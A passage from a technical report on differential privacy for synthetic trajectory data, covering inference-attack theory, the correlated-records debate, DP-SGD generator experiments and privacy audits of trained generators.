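He can apply the estimate equally well to a woman who moved to the town after the agency collected its data. But its accuracy depends on how closely she resembles the other visitors, and it would be badly wrong for someone who works in the café next door. Even among the original residents, anyone who assumes every Friday visitor is Muslim will mislabel 95 people.

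Political views can be easier to infer because the starting probability is often higher. If half the town supports a party, and 100 supporters and 2 other residents attend the local branch meeting, an attendee has a 98% chance of being a supporter. Deleting one supporter's record lowers that figure by 0.02 percentage points.

### Why a useful release cannot teach nothing about anyone

Dalenius's standard would also rule out the 71 points, because it requires that nobody can learn anything new about anyone from a release. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that no useful release can meet this standard when observers may have arbitrary outside knowledge. In the paper's example, an observer knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That alone reveals little about her height, but with a table of average heights by nationality, the observer can calculate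 it exactly, even if the table's data doesn't include Gross.

Dwork and Naor (2010) turn the story into a general construction in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Let $w$ be a string of bits that people learn from the release, such as answers to a list of questions about the data, and let $y$ be an $\ell$-bit secret.

1. A useful release teaches people something they could not have predicted. The proof requires that anyone's best guess at the whole of $w$, made in advance, succeeds with a probability of no more than $2^{-3\ell}$, with a little to spare.
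2. Knowing the secret does not usually make $w$ easy to guess. If it did, someone could guess $y$ at random, be right with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and then guess $w$ more often than step 1 allows.
3. A *randomness extractor*, a standard tool in cryptography, turns $w$ and a short random seed $s$ into $\ell$ bits $r$ that look like coin tosses, even to someone who knows $y$ and $s$.
4. A person who knows the data gives the attacker a hint consisting of $s$ and $y \oplus r$. The symbol $\oplus$ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. If $y$ is 1011 and $r$ is 0110, the attacker receives 1101.
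5. Without the release, the attacker cannot work out $r$, so 1101 could stand for any secret of that length.
6. With the release, the attacker learns $w$, computes $r$ from it, and recovers $1101 \oplus 0110 = 1011$.

Access to the release therefore raises the attacker's chance of success by at least

$$1 - (\gamma + \mu + \eta + 2^{-\ell}).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the probability that the database contains no secret of the required length, $\mu$ is the chance of finding one from the release without the hint, and $\eta$ measures how far $r$ is from perfect coin tosses. All four terms can be small, so the increase can be close to 1.

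A DP release contains noise, so attackers learn $w$ only approximately, and an ordinary extractor might give them the wrong $r$. Dwork and Naor solve this with a *fuzzy extractor*, which produces the same bits from any string close enough to the original. Noise defeats the attack only if it also destroys most of the information the release was meant to provide.

Dwork and Naor admit that their attacker is "arguably contrived". Whoever composes the hint must already know the secret and roughly what the attacker will learn from the release, and could simply tell the attacker the secret. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often real releases expose people. It does rule out any general promise of the kind Dalenius wanted, whether the publisher uses DP or a better method that nobody has invented yet.

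Encryption achieves a comparable goal because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. With statistics, no key separates the planner who needs the Friday pattern from the employer who misuses it, since both read the same data. Dwork therefore replaced the absolute goal with a relative one, in which joining a database adds little to a person's risk.

### A classifier made of private counts

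An attacker can do without the contrived hint by assuming that the target resembles the people in the data. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, built such an attack with a *naive Bayes classifier*, one of the simplest prediction methods. It takes $m$ observable facts $t_1, \dots, t_m$ about a person and picks the sensitive value $s$ with the highest score:

$$\Pr[s] \times \Pr[t_1 \mid s] \times \cdots \times \Pr[t_m \mid s].$$

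The Friday example uses a single fact and gives scores of 0.03 for "Muslim" and 0.0095 for "not Muslim". Suppose the employer also knows that Alice shops at a halal grocer used by half of the town's Muslims and 5% of the others. The scores become 0.015 and 0.000475, and the probability that she is Muslim rises from 76% to 97%. The method is naive because it treats the clues as unrelated among people of the same religion, although Muslims who go to the mosque may also be more likely to use the grocer.

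All the probabilities come from counts, such as how many people in each occupation work more than 60 hours a week. Each person appears in only one count per observable fact, so deleting one person's record changes at most $m$ counts by one each. For epsilons between 0.1 and 1, the noise in each count is a single- or double-digit number, which is enough to hide one person but small compared with a count of thousands.

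Cormode tested the attack on 30,718 people in Adult, a public dataset drawn from a census-like survey. The classifier tried to predict occupation (14 possible values) and marital status (seven). Always guessing the most common value would be right 13% of the time for occupation and 45% for marital status. The attack's accuracy fell only gradually as the noise grew, and Cormode still judged it non-trivial at an epsilon of 0.01. For about a quarter of the people, the classifier gave one marital status a probability above 80%. In some tests on Adult and a second survey, predictions this confident were right about 85% of the time.

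The attack's classifier was about as accurate for people whose records Cormode had left out of the counts as for people whose records were included. Under DP's definition, the release caused the excluded people exactly zero privacy loss.

Cormode also compared DP with *l-diversity*, an older syntactic method that publishes people in groups with several different sensitive values and conceals which value belongs to whom. Another classifier-based attack is known to work against l-diversity, but with groups of seven it predicted occupation with less than 30% accuracy, making it less accurate than the attack on DP counts. This does not make l-diversity better overall, because it resisted the attack partly by blurring the relationship between occupation and the other attributes, which researchers also want to study.

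The experiment used counts that included the sensitive attribute, not a generator trained with DP-SGD. But anyone can compute the same counts from synthetic records with the same columns, and because this is post-processing, it doesn't increase epsilon. The accuracy of these counts depends on how well the generator reproduces the relationships between the columns.

### Relatives, congregations and other correlated records

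In the Friday example, Alice's record hardly matters because hundreds of strangers establish the pattern. Other people's records, such as her family's, can also reveal something about her in particular.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala made the general point in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). Suppose a secret about Alice has different answers in two possible databases, and the release almost always lets an observer tell the databases apart. Then there are circumstances in which both answers are equally likely before the release, and the observer almost always learns the right one from it. The proof assumes that the two databases are equally likely and that no others are possible. For example, Alice might be Muslim in one database, where 395 people stop on the block, and not Muslim in the other, where 100 people stop there. Any useful count would distinguish 395 from 100 and so reveal whether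 Alice is Muslim.

The theorem shows that a privacy guarantee against every observer needs some assumption about how records are related. Nobody's religion is tied to a whole town's movements, but families provide realistic cases of related records. Suppose ten relatives at one address either all attend Friday prayers or all stay away, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. The agency publishes a count of how many attend, with an epsilon of 0.5. If only Alice's attendance were in doubt, the count could change the observer's odds by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. Because all ten answers change together, the limit is $e^{5}$, or 148, which would raise the observer's probability that the family attends from 50% to 99.3%. If the family does attend and the agency uses Laplace noise, the usual choice for counts, half of all releases reach this limit.

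Dwork and Naor state the same limit, $e^{\varepsilon c}$, for any group of $c$ people. They say we should expect privacy bounds to weaken as groups grow, because the release is meant to describe large groups. The next table shows how much more likely an output can become when a whole group's records change.

| People in the group | Limit at epsilon 0.1 | Limit at epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
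| 5 | 1.6 | 148 |
| 50 | 148 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 300 | $10^{13}$ | $10^{130}$ |

At an epsilon of 0.1, DP can conceal where a prayer group of five meets, but it can't be relied on to conceal where a congregation of 300 does. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists property inference among the attacks against which DP offers trajectory data no formal protection, though DP does cover membership inference and the reconstruction of training records.

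These facts have led to a long argument over whether DP assumes that records are independent. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal say that it does in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. They attacked DP answers computed from data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, using friendships between users to infer where a particular person had been. Ma and colleagues, whose definition of semantic privacy this report uses, also say that standard DP methods assume independent records.

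Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, objected in the comments below Liu and colleagues' article. He wrote that DP never guaranteed that a secret would stay secret, only that taking part would not cause a disclosure, and that this holds however closely the records are related. He described DP as concealing the data that comes *from* each individual, not the data *about* each individual. Mittal answered that in social, communication and genetic data, withholding one's own record often fails to protect the secret, and that engineers who apply DP without noticing this may give users less protection than they expect.

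McSherry also questioned the experiment, in which Liu and colleagues measured some leakage even at an epsilon of zero, when the answers cannot depend on the data. Liu explained that the known relationships between users leak information by themselves. That is true, but the release does not cause that part of the leakage.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, resolve the disagreement by separating two questions. Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. The first question is how the survey's result changes if someone alters only Ada's answer. DP limits this effect to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, with no assumption about how Ada and Byron are related. The second question is how the result would be expected to differ if Ada turned out to have the disease. Byron would then be more likely to have it too, so Ada's status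 can affect the result through both answers, and the factor can be as large as $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

In symbols, DP limits how far the distribution of the output $O$ changes under an intervention on Ada's record $D_i$, written

$$\Pr[O = o \mid \mathrm{do}(D_i = d)],$$

when $d$ changes. The same limit applies to the ordinary conditional probability $\Pr[O = o \mid D_i = d]$ only under an extra assumption, such as that the records are independent or that the observer already knows all the others. Critics who say that DP needs independence are thinking of the second quantity, and its defenders of the first.

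The distinction fits religion well. Replacing Alice's trips in the database with a stranger's would not change the Friday pattern. But learning that Alice is Muslim would change what an observer expects of her relatives' trips, and learning about their trips would change what he believes about her.

### Is statistical inference a privacy violation?

In 2021 this question became part of a public dispute over the US census. The Census Bureau planned to protect the 2020 results with DP, and Kenny and colleagues tested a trial version of the protected data in a working paper. They predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Predictions based on the DP data were as accurate as those based on the published 2010 census, and they concluded that DP might not protect privacy universally.

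Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the result showed DP working as intended. They argue that a study of smoking and cancer does not violate the privacy of a smoker born after it, even though it reveals that his risk is raised, because calling this a violation would define science as a privacy attack. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies DP to the 2020 census, makes the same objection to comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a release, because under that comparison all general knowledge counts as a violation.

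Bun and colleagues also argue that such a prediction is not about the individual, since it changes when she moves house or changes her name. This argument is less convincing because, although the pattern describes a population, the employer who applies it to Alice forms a belief about her. She could change his prediction by staying away from the mosque, but she would have to give up the practice she may want to keep private.

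Cormode says that "an attack is in the eye of the beholder". An attacker who believes he knows a person's secret does not care whether that person's record was in the data. He would not have paid for a large genetic study himself, but once someone publishes its statistics, he can build his classifier at no cost. He may be wrong about a person, since he cannot tell from the classifier which of its guesses are correct, but Cormode notes that a blackmailer can perhaps tolerate a few false accusations.

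The dispute is about whether the word "privacy" should cover the inferences that DP still allows, not about the theorems. Both sides can accept that DP limits the effect of one record without assuming that records are independent, that it leaves the patterns of large groups intact, and that no useful release can prevent every inference.

A slide presentation by Li (2022), *Differential Privacy*, lists some of the meanings that the legal scholar Daniel Solove has found in the word "privacy", and whether Alice loses privacy in the Friday example depends on which one is used. If privacy is secrecy, the agency has kept her trips secret. If it is control over how others use information about oneself, the employer has taken some of that control away, though the agency may have had nothing to do with his seeing her on the block. McSherry doubts that protection from such inferences should count as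 privacy at all, because Alice would need a say over what other people disclose. He raises the case of a relative's genome, and whether she should be allowed to stop her brother from giving his to a study because it resembles hers. In the Friday example, she would need a veto over the disclosure of 299 strangers' trips.

How much a particular release adds to what people already know is a separate, empirical question. If the mosque is on every map and the whole town knows when Friday prayers take place, the synthetic trips add almost nothing to what the employer can infer from his sighting of Alice. But if the same 300 people meet in an unmarked room above a shop because their faith or party is unpopular, the weekly peak in the synthetic data may be the first sign to outsiders that the group exists. Both releases have the same DP guarantee, with the same epsilon, although the second could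 put people in danger.

The comparison with smoking is a strong argument against banning all statistical inference, but a much weaker one against a request to hide one pattern, because a publisher who removes the Friday peak from the synthetic trips can still publish the morning rush hour. Definitions such as Pufferfish and attribute privacy are attempts to formalize such requests, but the publisher has to decide in advance which secrets to protect.

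## Experiments on usefulness: what DP-SGD leaves of location data

The Friday example depends on synthetic trips reproducing a weekly peak on one city block. This is difficult for the trajectory generators built so far. Several could not reproduce a street plan even without DP noise, and noise makes most of them worse.

### Trouble before any noise

In their 2024 survey, Buchholz and colleagues tested six generators that need no complete real trip as input, which makes them candidates for DP-SGD. They trained all six without noise. The models did reasonably well on a preliminary task, drawing handwritten digits row by row, but none of them put its points where the real ones were when trained on real movements (check-ins from New York and the GeoLife tracks from Beijing).

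A simple recurrent network clustered its points around the middle of the map. A variant that received each trip's real starting point did better, but its points didn't follow the roads, and using the real starting points would have leaked private data. The most promising model, which combined a network designed for point clouds with an LSTM, roughly matched the New York data but failed on the Beijing data. The point-cloud network can reproduce fine street detail when it only has to generate unordered points, so the difficulty seems to be getting the locations and their order right at the same time.

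Merhi and colleagues then trained two GANs with and without noise, on only 3,079 trips from New York and 7,270 from Beijing. Without noise, their ConvGAN placed its points better than a recurrent GAN did, but it was bad at time: in 15% of the steps in its Beijing trips, and 22% in New York, the clock ran backwards. At a nominal epsilon of 10, its Beijing points formed an almost featureless heap, centred where the real points were densest. (The noise was in the generator only, so that epsilon is unproven.)

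The recurrent GAN is a warning about scores. Trained with noise, it got the best results of all four models on both measures of spatial fit in New York, although its output was mostly noise. One of the two measures was the *Hausdorff distance* between the real points $A$ and the synthetic points $B$:

$$\mathrm{HD}(A,B)=\max\bigl(h(A,B),\,h(B,A)\bigr),\qquad h(X,Y)=\max_{x\in X}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,Y)$$

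Here $\mathrm{dist}(x,Y)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $Y$. The measure is the distance from the most isolated point to the other set. If a model scatters points over the whole map, every real point has a synthetic one nearby, so the score can look excellent.

### The 2025 comparison

Buchholz and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2025, using about 1.56 million taxi trips from Porto, each resampled to 100 points, and 69,504 GeoLife trips of 200 points. They compared the diffusion model DiffTraj, a GAN and a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses each trip to a few numbers, with some randomness, and its decoder rebuilds the trip from them. Feeding random numbers to the decoder generates a new trip. All three models used similar building blocks, so that differences in the results would come mainly from the type of model.

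The researchers trained each model for about 100,000 steps, both with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 10 and without it. They ran every configuration five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time. They then compared 3,000 synthetic trips with 3,000 held-out real ones on eleven measures. Three compare the overall maps of points, and two cover local densities and busy spots. Three more pair each synthetic trip with a real one and measure the distance between them, and the last three compare trip lengths, diameters and start-end pairs.

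Buchholz and colleagues rely mostly on two of the map measures. For the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) they divide the city into 64 by 64 cells and compare the share of points in each. If $p$ and $q$ are the real and synthetic shares and $m$ is their average,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

Identical maps score 0. If the real points are split evenly between two districts but 90% of the synthetic points are in one of them, this formula gives about 0.10.

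The *sliced Wasserstein distance* (SWD) measures how far points would have to move to turn one map into the other. It projects both sets of points onto many lines, pairs the points in order along each line and averages the gaps between pairs. If the real points on a line are at 0, 1 and 5 km and the synthetic ones are at 1, 1 and 4 km, the gaps are 1, 0 and 1 km, and the average is 0.67 km. JSD treats a point in the wrong cell the same whether that cell is next door or across town, while SWD depends on how far the point is misplaced. A shift of one block therefore barely changes SWD, though it can determine whether a trip seems to end at a mosque or at the café beside it.

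Each table entry gives the result without DP-SGD, then the result with it. Lower is better. "Real figures" are the eight numbers, such as the start and end cells, that DiffTraj can take from a real trip.

| Model and input | Porto JSD | Porto SWD × 1,000 | GeoLife JSD | GeoLife SWD × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no input | 0.041 → 0.105 | 3.3 → 2.7 | 0.113 → 0.404 | 9.7 → 39.2 |
| Diffusion, real figures | 0.031 → 0.097 | 0.5 → 1.1 | 0.092 → 0.350 | 1.2 → 46.6 |
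| VAE, no input | 0.061 → 0.205 | 1.5 → 12.3 | 0.146 → 0.372 | 8.7 → 47.5 |
| VAE, real figures | 0.050 → 0.108 | 0.5 → 1.3 | 0.083 → 0.156 | 1.1 → 2.6 |
| GAN, no input | 0.109 → 0.107 | 3.2 → 4.0 | 0.264 → 0.220 | 7.9 → 9.3 |
| GAN, real figures | 0.114 → 0.084 | 2.3 → 1.5 | 0.251 → 0.148 | 5.0 → 2.9 |

DP-SGD made the diffusion model and the VAE clearly worse on both datasets. The one exception is the SWD of the diffusion model without input on Porto, which Buchholz and colleagues treat as an outlier because the same model's JSD rose 2.6-fold. The divergence between real trip lengths and that model's synthetic ones also rose, about ninefold.

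On the maps, the generated Porto trips kept the overall shape of the city but lost the road network. The GeoLife results were largely unusable. Porto has more than twenty times as many trips as GeoLife, and the noise distorts the results less when there are more records.

Training also took longer, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every trip. Buchholz and colleagues report that it made training five to ten times slower. In their own timings on Porto, the GAN was about six times slower and the diffusion model nine times, but the VAE was 13 to 14 times slower. The slowest deep-learning run, a diffusion model with inputs, took 53 hours on a top-end graphics processor.

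### Did the GAN win?

Buchholz and colleagues conclude that the GAN is the best of the three models under DP-SGD. Without inputs, it leads by a large margin on GeoLife, but the diffusion model scores slightly better on Porto on both measures in the table. They describe the VAE as consistently poor under DP-SGD, but with real figures as input, it performs about as well as the GAN on GeoLife and beats it on Porto by SWD.

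The comparison also favours the GAN in two ways. Only its generator received noise, so there is no valid proof that it meets the stated epsilon. The generator also got 100,000 updates with DP but only 20,000 without, because the discriminator took one step per generator step with DP and five without. The researchers tried giving the non-private GAN five times as many steps, and it still fell short of the other two models, so the schedule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

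Apart from the GAN, the DP-SGD models have little advantage on small datasets over PrivTrace, a 2023 method that uses no neural network. PrivTrace divides the map into cells that are finer where traffic is dense. It counts how often trips move from one cell to the next, and from each pair of cells to a third, adds noise to the counts, and generates trips by a random walk that follows the noisy frequencies. At an epsilon of 10 on GeoLife, its JSD was 0.30 and its SWD 15.0 (times 1,000). The best diffusion model with both training and inputs protected had 0.26 and 15.2.

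The hotspot test takes the busiest 5% of cells on a 128 by 128 grid and measures the overlap between the real and synthetic sets, with 1 for a perfect match. On GeoLife, PrivTrace was well ahead, with 0.79 against 0.57 for that diffusion model. On Porto it was behind, with 0.67 against 0.83 for the diffusion model without input. PrivTrace might have scored higher on Porto with the settings described in its paper. Its published code uses different fixed settings, which Buchholz and colleagues kept because the program never finished with the paper's formulas.

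### Inputs and epsilon

Without DP-SGD, real inputs improve the generated data, cutting the SWD on Porto by 84% for the diffusion model, 64% for the VAE and 27% for the GAN. However, they also give the generator real start and end cells, which the training guarantee does not cover.

The DP embedding, the noisy summary meant to replace them, recovers only part of this benefit. Without DP-SGD, it was no better than using no input. Combined with DP-SGD, it helped the GAN on both datasets and the diffusion model on GeoLife, where the SWD fell from 39.2 to 15.2. On Porto, however, it made the diffusion model worse, raising the SWD from 2.7 to 5.9.

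Raising the embedding's epsilon brings the synthetic trips closer to the real ones. With a complete real trip as input and an epsilon of 5, the synthetic trip strayed on average up to 3.5 km from the original. The distance fell to 2.8 km at an epsilon of 10 and to 0.8 km at 100, slightly closer than with the eight unprotected figures. This closeness is the study's measure of usefulness, but it also measures the exposure of anyone whose trip was used as input.

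The effect of the training epsilon depended on the dataset. This table gives the hotspot overlap for the diffusion model without input on GeoLife:

| Epsilon | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | no DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot overlap | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Even at an epsilon of 50, where the guarantee offers practically no protection against a well-informed attacker, the model performed worse than it did without DP. On Porto, the overlap was about 0.83 at all four epsilon values, compared with 0.90 without DP-SGD. Reducing the noise did not help there, which suggests that much of the damage on large datasets comes from something else. Clipping may be one cause, since the clipping norm stayed at 0.1 throughout. A full search for better settings would have taken too much computation, so some of these losses may be avoidable. The confidence intervals are also wide, with five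 runs each.

### Generators designed around the noise

*HRNet* (Takagi, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is also a trajectory generator trained with DP-SGD, although the 2025 study names ConvGAN as the only earlier one. HRNet was designed to be less affected by the noise. It reduces each trip to its stops, each recorded as a grid cell and a time slot, and uses a recurrent network to predict the next stop.

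An ordinary network of this kind stores a separate row of parameters for every cell, and more parameters mean more total noise. HRNet instead starts with a single vector for the whole map and repeatedly splits each vector into four, one for each quarter of its square, until it has a vector for every cell. On a 64 by 64 grid, this takes 47,942 parameters, compared with 276,134 for the ordinary network. HRNet also learns the easier task of predicting the next stop on coarser grids. Before the main training, it trains on a noisy table of moves from large regions to small cells, which uses part of the epsilon.

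With 10,000 training trips and an epsilon of 2, HRNet reproduced the next stop and the final destination better than PrivTrace, the ordinary network trained with DP-SGD, and a clustering method, on both GeoLife and a survey of daily movements in Tokyo. Takagi and colleagues say that HRNet was superior on all measures, but in their table PrivTrace matched the distances people travelled more closely on the Tokyo data (a divergence of 0.018 against 0.057). PrivTrace and clustering also did better than HRNet in some tests at epsilons below 1.

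*Leveraging the Spatial Hierarchy* (2025) presents a two-stage diffusion generator that first chooses a sequence of road segments and then fills in the exact GPS points. Engineers can apply DP-SGD to either stage or to both. On 636,000 phone trajectories from Singapore, the spatial JSD was 0.0043 without DP-SGD, 0.0052 with it in the first stage only, 0.0246 in the second only and 0.0223 in both. These figures are much smaller than those for Porto, but the grid has only 30 by 30 cells, each roughly 0.9 by 1.7 km, which is too coarse to tell one building's visitors from another's.

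The researchers present the first-stage variant as a good balance between privacy and usefulness, but its second stage trains without noise on the exact GPS points of the same trips. The finished trips therefore have no DP guarantee, and the small loss of usefulness is weak evidence of how large the loss would be with a full guarantee.

*diffGHOST* (2026) pursues a different protection, a diffusion generator that does not reproduce memorised trips. A stop that hundreds of people share is not a memorised trip, so this protection, even if it works, would presumably leave the Friday peak in place too.

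### What a blurred map still shows

The generators in the 2025 study produce coordinates without times, so nobody can identify Friday prayers from the generated trips, but the trips could still show places. Most of Porto's busiest hotspot cells, which measure roughly 120 by 145 metres, remained after DP-SGD. One of them might contain a party headquarters on a main square, but probably not a small mosque on a side street. With the road network blurred, trips to the mosque could end several doors away or disappear.

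The published scores are not enough to determine which of these happened. Suppose 300 of the 1.25 million training trips in Porto end at one mosque. A sample of 3,000 trips from a perfect generator would then include an average of 0.7 trips to the mosque, so all eleven measures would be much the same if the generator never produced such trips. An attacker with access to the generator could draw a far larger sample. The diffusion model took about 20 seconds to produce 3,000 trips, so a million would take about two hours and would include about 240 trips to the mosque if the model had preserved their share of the training data.

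Small groups are likely to lose more than large ones, because the signal grows with the number of visitors while the noise stays the same. At an epsilon of 10, one trip can shift the outcome of a whole training run by roughly two standard deviations of the noise, but most of a trip's gradient concerns ordinary things such as main roads. Nobody knows what share concerns the stop at the mosque. If it were 1%, ten such trips would shift the result by at most 0.2 standard deviations, which is lost in the noise. Three hundred trips could shift it by 6, and ten thousand by 200.

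Clipping can add to the imbalance. A model usually fits unusual trips worse, so their gradients tend to be longer. A clipping norm of 0.1 cuts an unusual trip's gradient of length 1 to a tenth of its size but leaves a common trip's gradient of length 0.1 unchanged.

Takagi and colleagues trained generators on 20,000 commuting trips and compared the average generated commute to each destination with the real average. The ordinary network with DP-SGD made many commutes too long, especially to destinations with few commuters. HRNet stayed close to the real averages even there. But HRNet assumes that neighbouring cells behave alike, and Takagi and colleagues warn that it may do worse on cells unlike their surroundings. On artificial data in which neighbours had nothing in common, its coarse-grid training made the results worse. A place of worship that draws people from across the city, in a street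 where everyone else is local, could make its cell unlike those around it.

These errors are in commuting distances, so they are weak evidence about whether religion can be inferred. Several of the studies begin by warning that trajectories reveal religious or political beliefs, but none tests whether anyone can still infer such beliefs from the trips a DP-SGD generator produces.

The closest experiment to inferring religion or politics is a usefulness test by Takagi and colleagues. Some GeoLife trips are labelled with the means of transport: bike, walking, car, bus or train. The researchers trained generators on labelled trips at an epsilon of 3, trained a classifier only on the synthetic output, and used it to label real trips. Inferring the means of transport this way is technically an attribute inference attack, although a harmless one.

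| Training data for the classifier | Correct means of transport |
|---|---|
| Real trips | 78.2% |
| Synthetic trips, ordinary network without DP-SGD | 73.4% |
| Synthetic trips, HRNet, epsilon 3 | 58.3% |
| Synthetic trips, ordinary network, epsilon 3 | 48.3% |

DP-SGD made the inference less accurate but didn't prevent it. Guessing at random among five options would be right 20% of the time, and always guessing the most common option would be right more often. Religion could be harder to infer, because location data rarely comes with religious labels and an attacker would have to use a map to work out what each place is.

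The two DP rows in the table have the same epsilon, but the better network scores ten percentage points higher on the same data. In the test of next-location prediction, also at an epsilon of 3, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 23.1%, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary network without DP-SGD. Any protection that a blurred map gives mosque-goers or party members therefore depends on the quality of the generator. An agency that switches to a better generator could keep the same epsilon, truthfully say that the privacy guarantee has not changed, and still publish a pattern that the old generator had lost. Bouras and colleagues argue that attacks outside the scope of DP call for empirical testing, and here the agency would have to repeat the tests with every new model.

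## Attacks and audits: what leaks from trained generators

Researchers test a generator by attacking it and measuring what they can recover. A successful attack gives a lower bound on leakage, but a failed one shows only that the generator resisted that attack, as Buchholz and colleagues stress in their 2024 survey. They still recommend running at least one practical attack on every trajectory generator, even one with a privacy proof, because many published proofs in the field have turned out to be wrong.

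### A generator that learns to copy

*LSTM-TrajGAN*, one of the best-known trajectory GANs, has no DP guarantee. Rao, Gao and colleagues (2020) built it to take a complete real trip, mix in random noise and produce a synthetic trip of the same length. They tested its privacy on check-ins by 193 people in New York, using *trajectory-user linking*, in which a classifier tries to name the person behind each trip. The classifier named the right person for 93.8% of the real trips and 45.9% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic trips gave better protection than two methods that shift points at random, but a blind guess would be right only about 0.5% of the time.

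The result also depended on the training settings. Doubling the learning rate raised the classifier's accuracy on synthetic trips to 84.1%, and the trips became easier to link as training went on. The cause is the loss function, which penalises the generator for every difference between its output and the real trip in place, time and type of venue. These penalties are smallest when the generator returns its input unchanged. The noise does not prevent this, because it enters through a layer that computes roughly

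$$F(x,n) = W_x\,x + W_n\,n + b$$

from the trip $x$ and the noise $n$. Training can shrink the weights $W_n$ towards zero, and the generator then ignores the noise.

Buchholz and colleagues tested this by training the model for the usual 2,000 batches and then for ten times as many, which took about 25 minutes.

| Data | Training batches | Average distance between output and input | Points with a different hour |
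|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2,000 | 838 m | 7.8% |
| New York | 20,000 | 183 m | 0.00% |
| Beijing | 2,000 | 492 m | 3.2% |
| Beijing | 20,000 | 133 m | 0.01% |

If Alice's Friday trip were the input, the longer-trained model would typically place a synthetic person within a few streets of the mosque at the right hour. The leak comes entirely from her own record, but DP-SGD would not stop it because the trip is a conditional input.

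Buchholz and colleagues also ran a reconstruction attack that they had developed against older protection methods. The attack uses a neural network trained on pairs of protected and original trips to reverse the protection's distortion in new trips. The researchers trained LSTM-TrajGAN for the usual 2,000 batches on half of the data and generated synthetic trips from the other half. They trained the attack on two thirds of the resulting pairs and tested it on the rest. The average distance from the original trips was 25% lower for the reconstructed trips than for the synthetic ones in New York, and 35% lower in Beijing. An attacker needs some real trips for training, but anyone who can run the generator on their own trips can produce suitable pairs.

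### Why the same model passes a membership test

In May 2026, Bouras and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on four trajectory generators, none of them trained with DP. They gave the attacker full access to each trained model. For the two GANs, the attack used the discriminator's score, on the theory that a discriminator that has memorised its training trips will rate them as more realistic than other trips. For the two diffusion models, the attack added noise to a trip at 50 random stages and measured how accurately the network removed it. A small error suggests that the trip was in the training data.

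| Generator | Type | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | GAN | GeoLife | 0.70 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | GAN | New York check-ins | 0.50 |
| DiffTraj | diffusion | taxi trips in Chengdu | 0.50 |
| Diff-RNTraj | diffusion | taxi trips in Chengdu | 0.49 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the attack found clear leakage in MoveSim and none in the other three.

LSTM-TrajGAN can pass this test and still expose people because the membership test only detects traces of the training trips. The reconstruction attack recovers the trips that someone feeds into the finished model, and in the experiment these were not training trips. A model that returned its input unchanged would score exactly 0.5 on the membership test, since it stores nothing about the training trips, yet it would publish every trip it received.

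It also matters which part of the model an attack targets. Bouras and colleagues examined LSTM-TrajGAN's discriminator, which has little influence on the generator. When Buchholz and colleagues trained the generator on New York data without any feedback from the discriminator, its output was on average 789 m from the input, compared with 763 m with feedback. Memorization in this discriminator is therefore weak evidence of leakage from the generator.

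An attack's AUC can also be near 0.5 when a few people are at high risk. Suppose an attack recognised 20 of 2,000 training trips with certainty and guessed on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.505, and with samples of this size, chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.01.

A high AUC does not necessarily violate DP either. Leaving delta aside, the highest AUC that DP allows equals the highest certainty an observer can reach from a 50% prior, which is 0.73 at an epsilon of 1. MoveSim's AUC of 0.70 therefore implies that its epsilon, if it has one, is at least 0.85. At an epsilon of 10, almost any AUC would be compatible with the guarantee.

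Theory gives some reason to expect membership attacks to be weak when the training set is large. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, study an attacker who can draw unlimited records from a GAN but cannot see inside it. Under their assumptions, the gap between the share of members the attacker catches and the share of non-members wrongly flagged shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of training records, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

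Their result for DP is much less reassuring. A GAN trained without noise has an inherent guarantee in which delta grows in proportion to $n/m$, where $n$ is the number of published synthetic records and $m$ is the number of training records. Publishing $n$ randomly chosen training records gives a delta of the same order. For 3,000 synthetic trips and 1.25 million real ones, $n/m$ is 0.0024, about 12,000 times the delta recommended for a dataset of that size. Lin and colleagues conclude that a meaningful guarantee needs an additional technique such as DP-SGD.

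### How an audit produces an epsilon

When a model has a stated epsilon, researchers can test whether attacks succeed more often than that epsilon allows. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro did this for six programs that generate synthetic tables with DP. Their paper, *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024), describes the procedure:

1. Choose a target record and two datasets that differ only in that record. To find an exposed target, the researchers shortlisted 100 unusual records, ran a quick attack on each, and kept the one that was easiest to detect.
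2. Train thousands of generators, some on each dataset. Each experiment used 10,000.
3. Use most of them to teach an attack to tell the two groups apart. Here 6,000 models trained the attack and 2,000 set its decision threshold.
4. Run the attack on the remaining 2,000 models and count its errors.
5. Convert the error rates into an epsilon.

The conversion starts from upper confidence limits on the rate of false alarms, $\bar\alpha$, and the rate of missed targets, $\bar\beta$:

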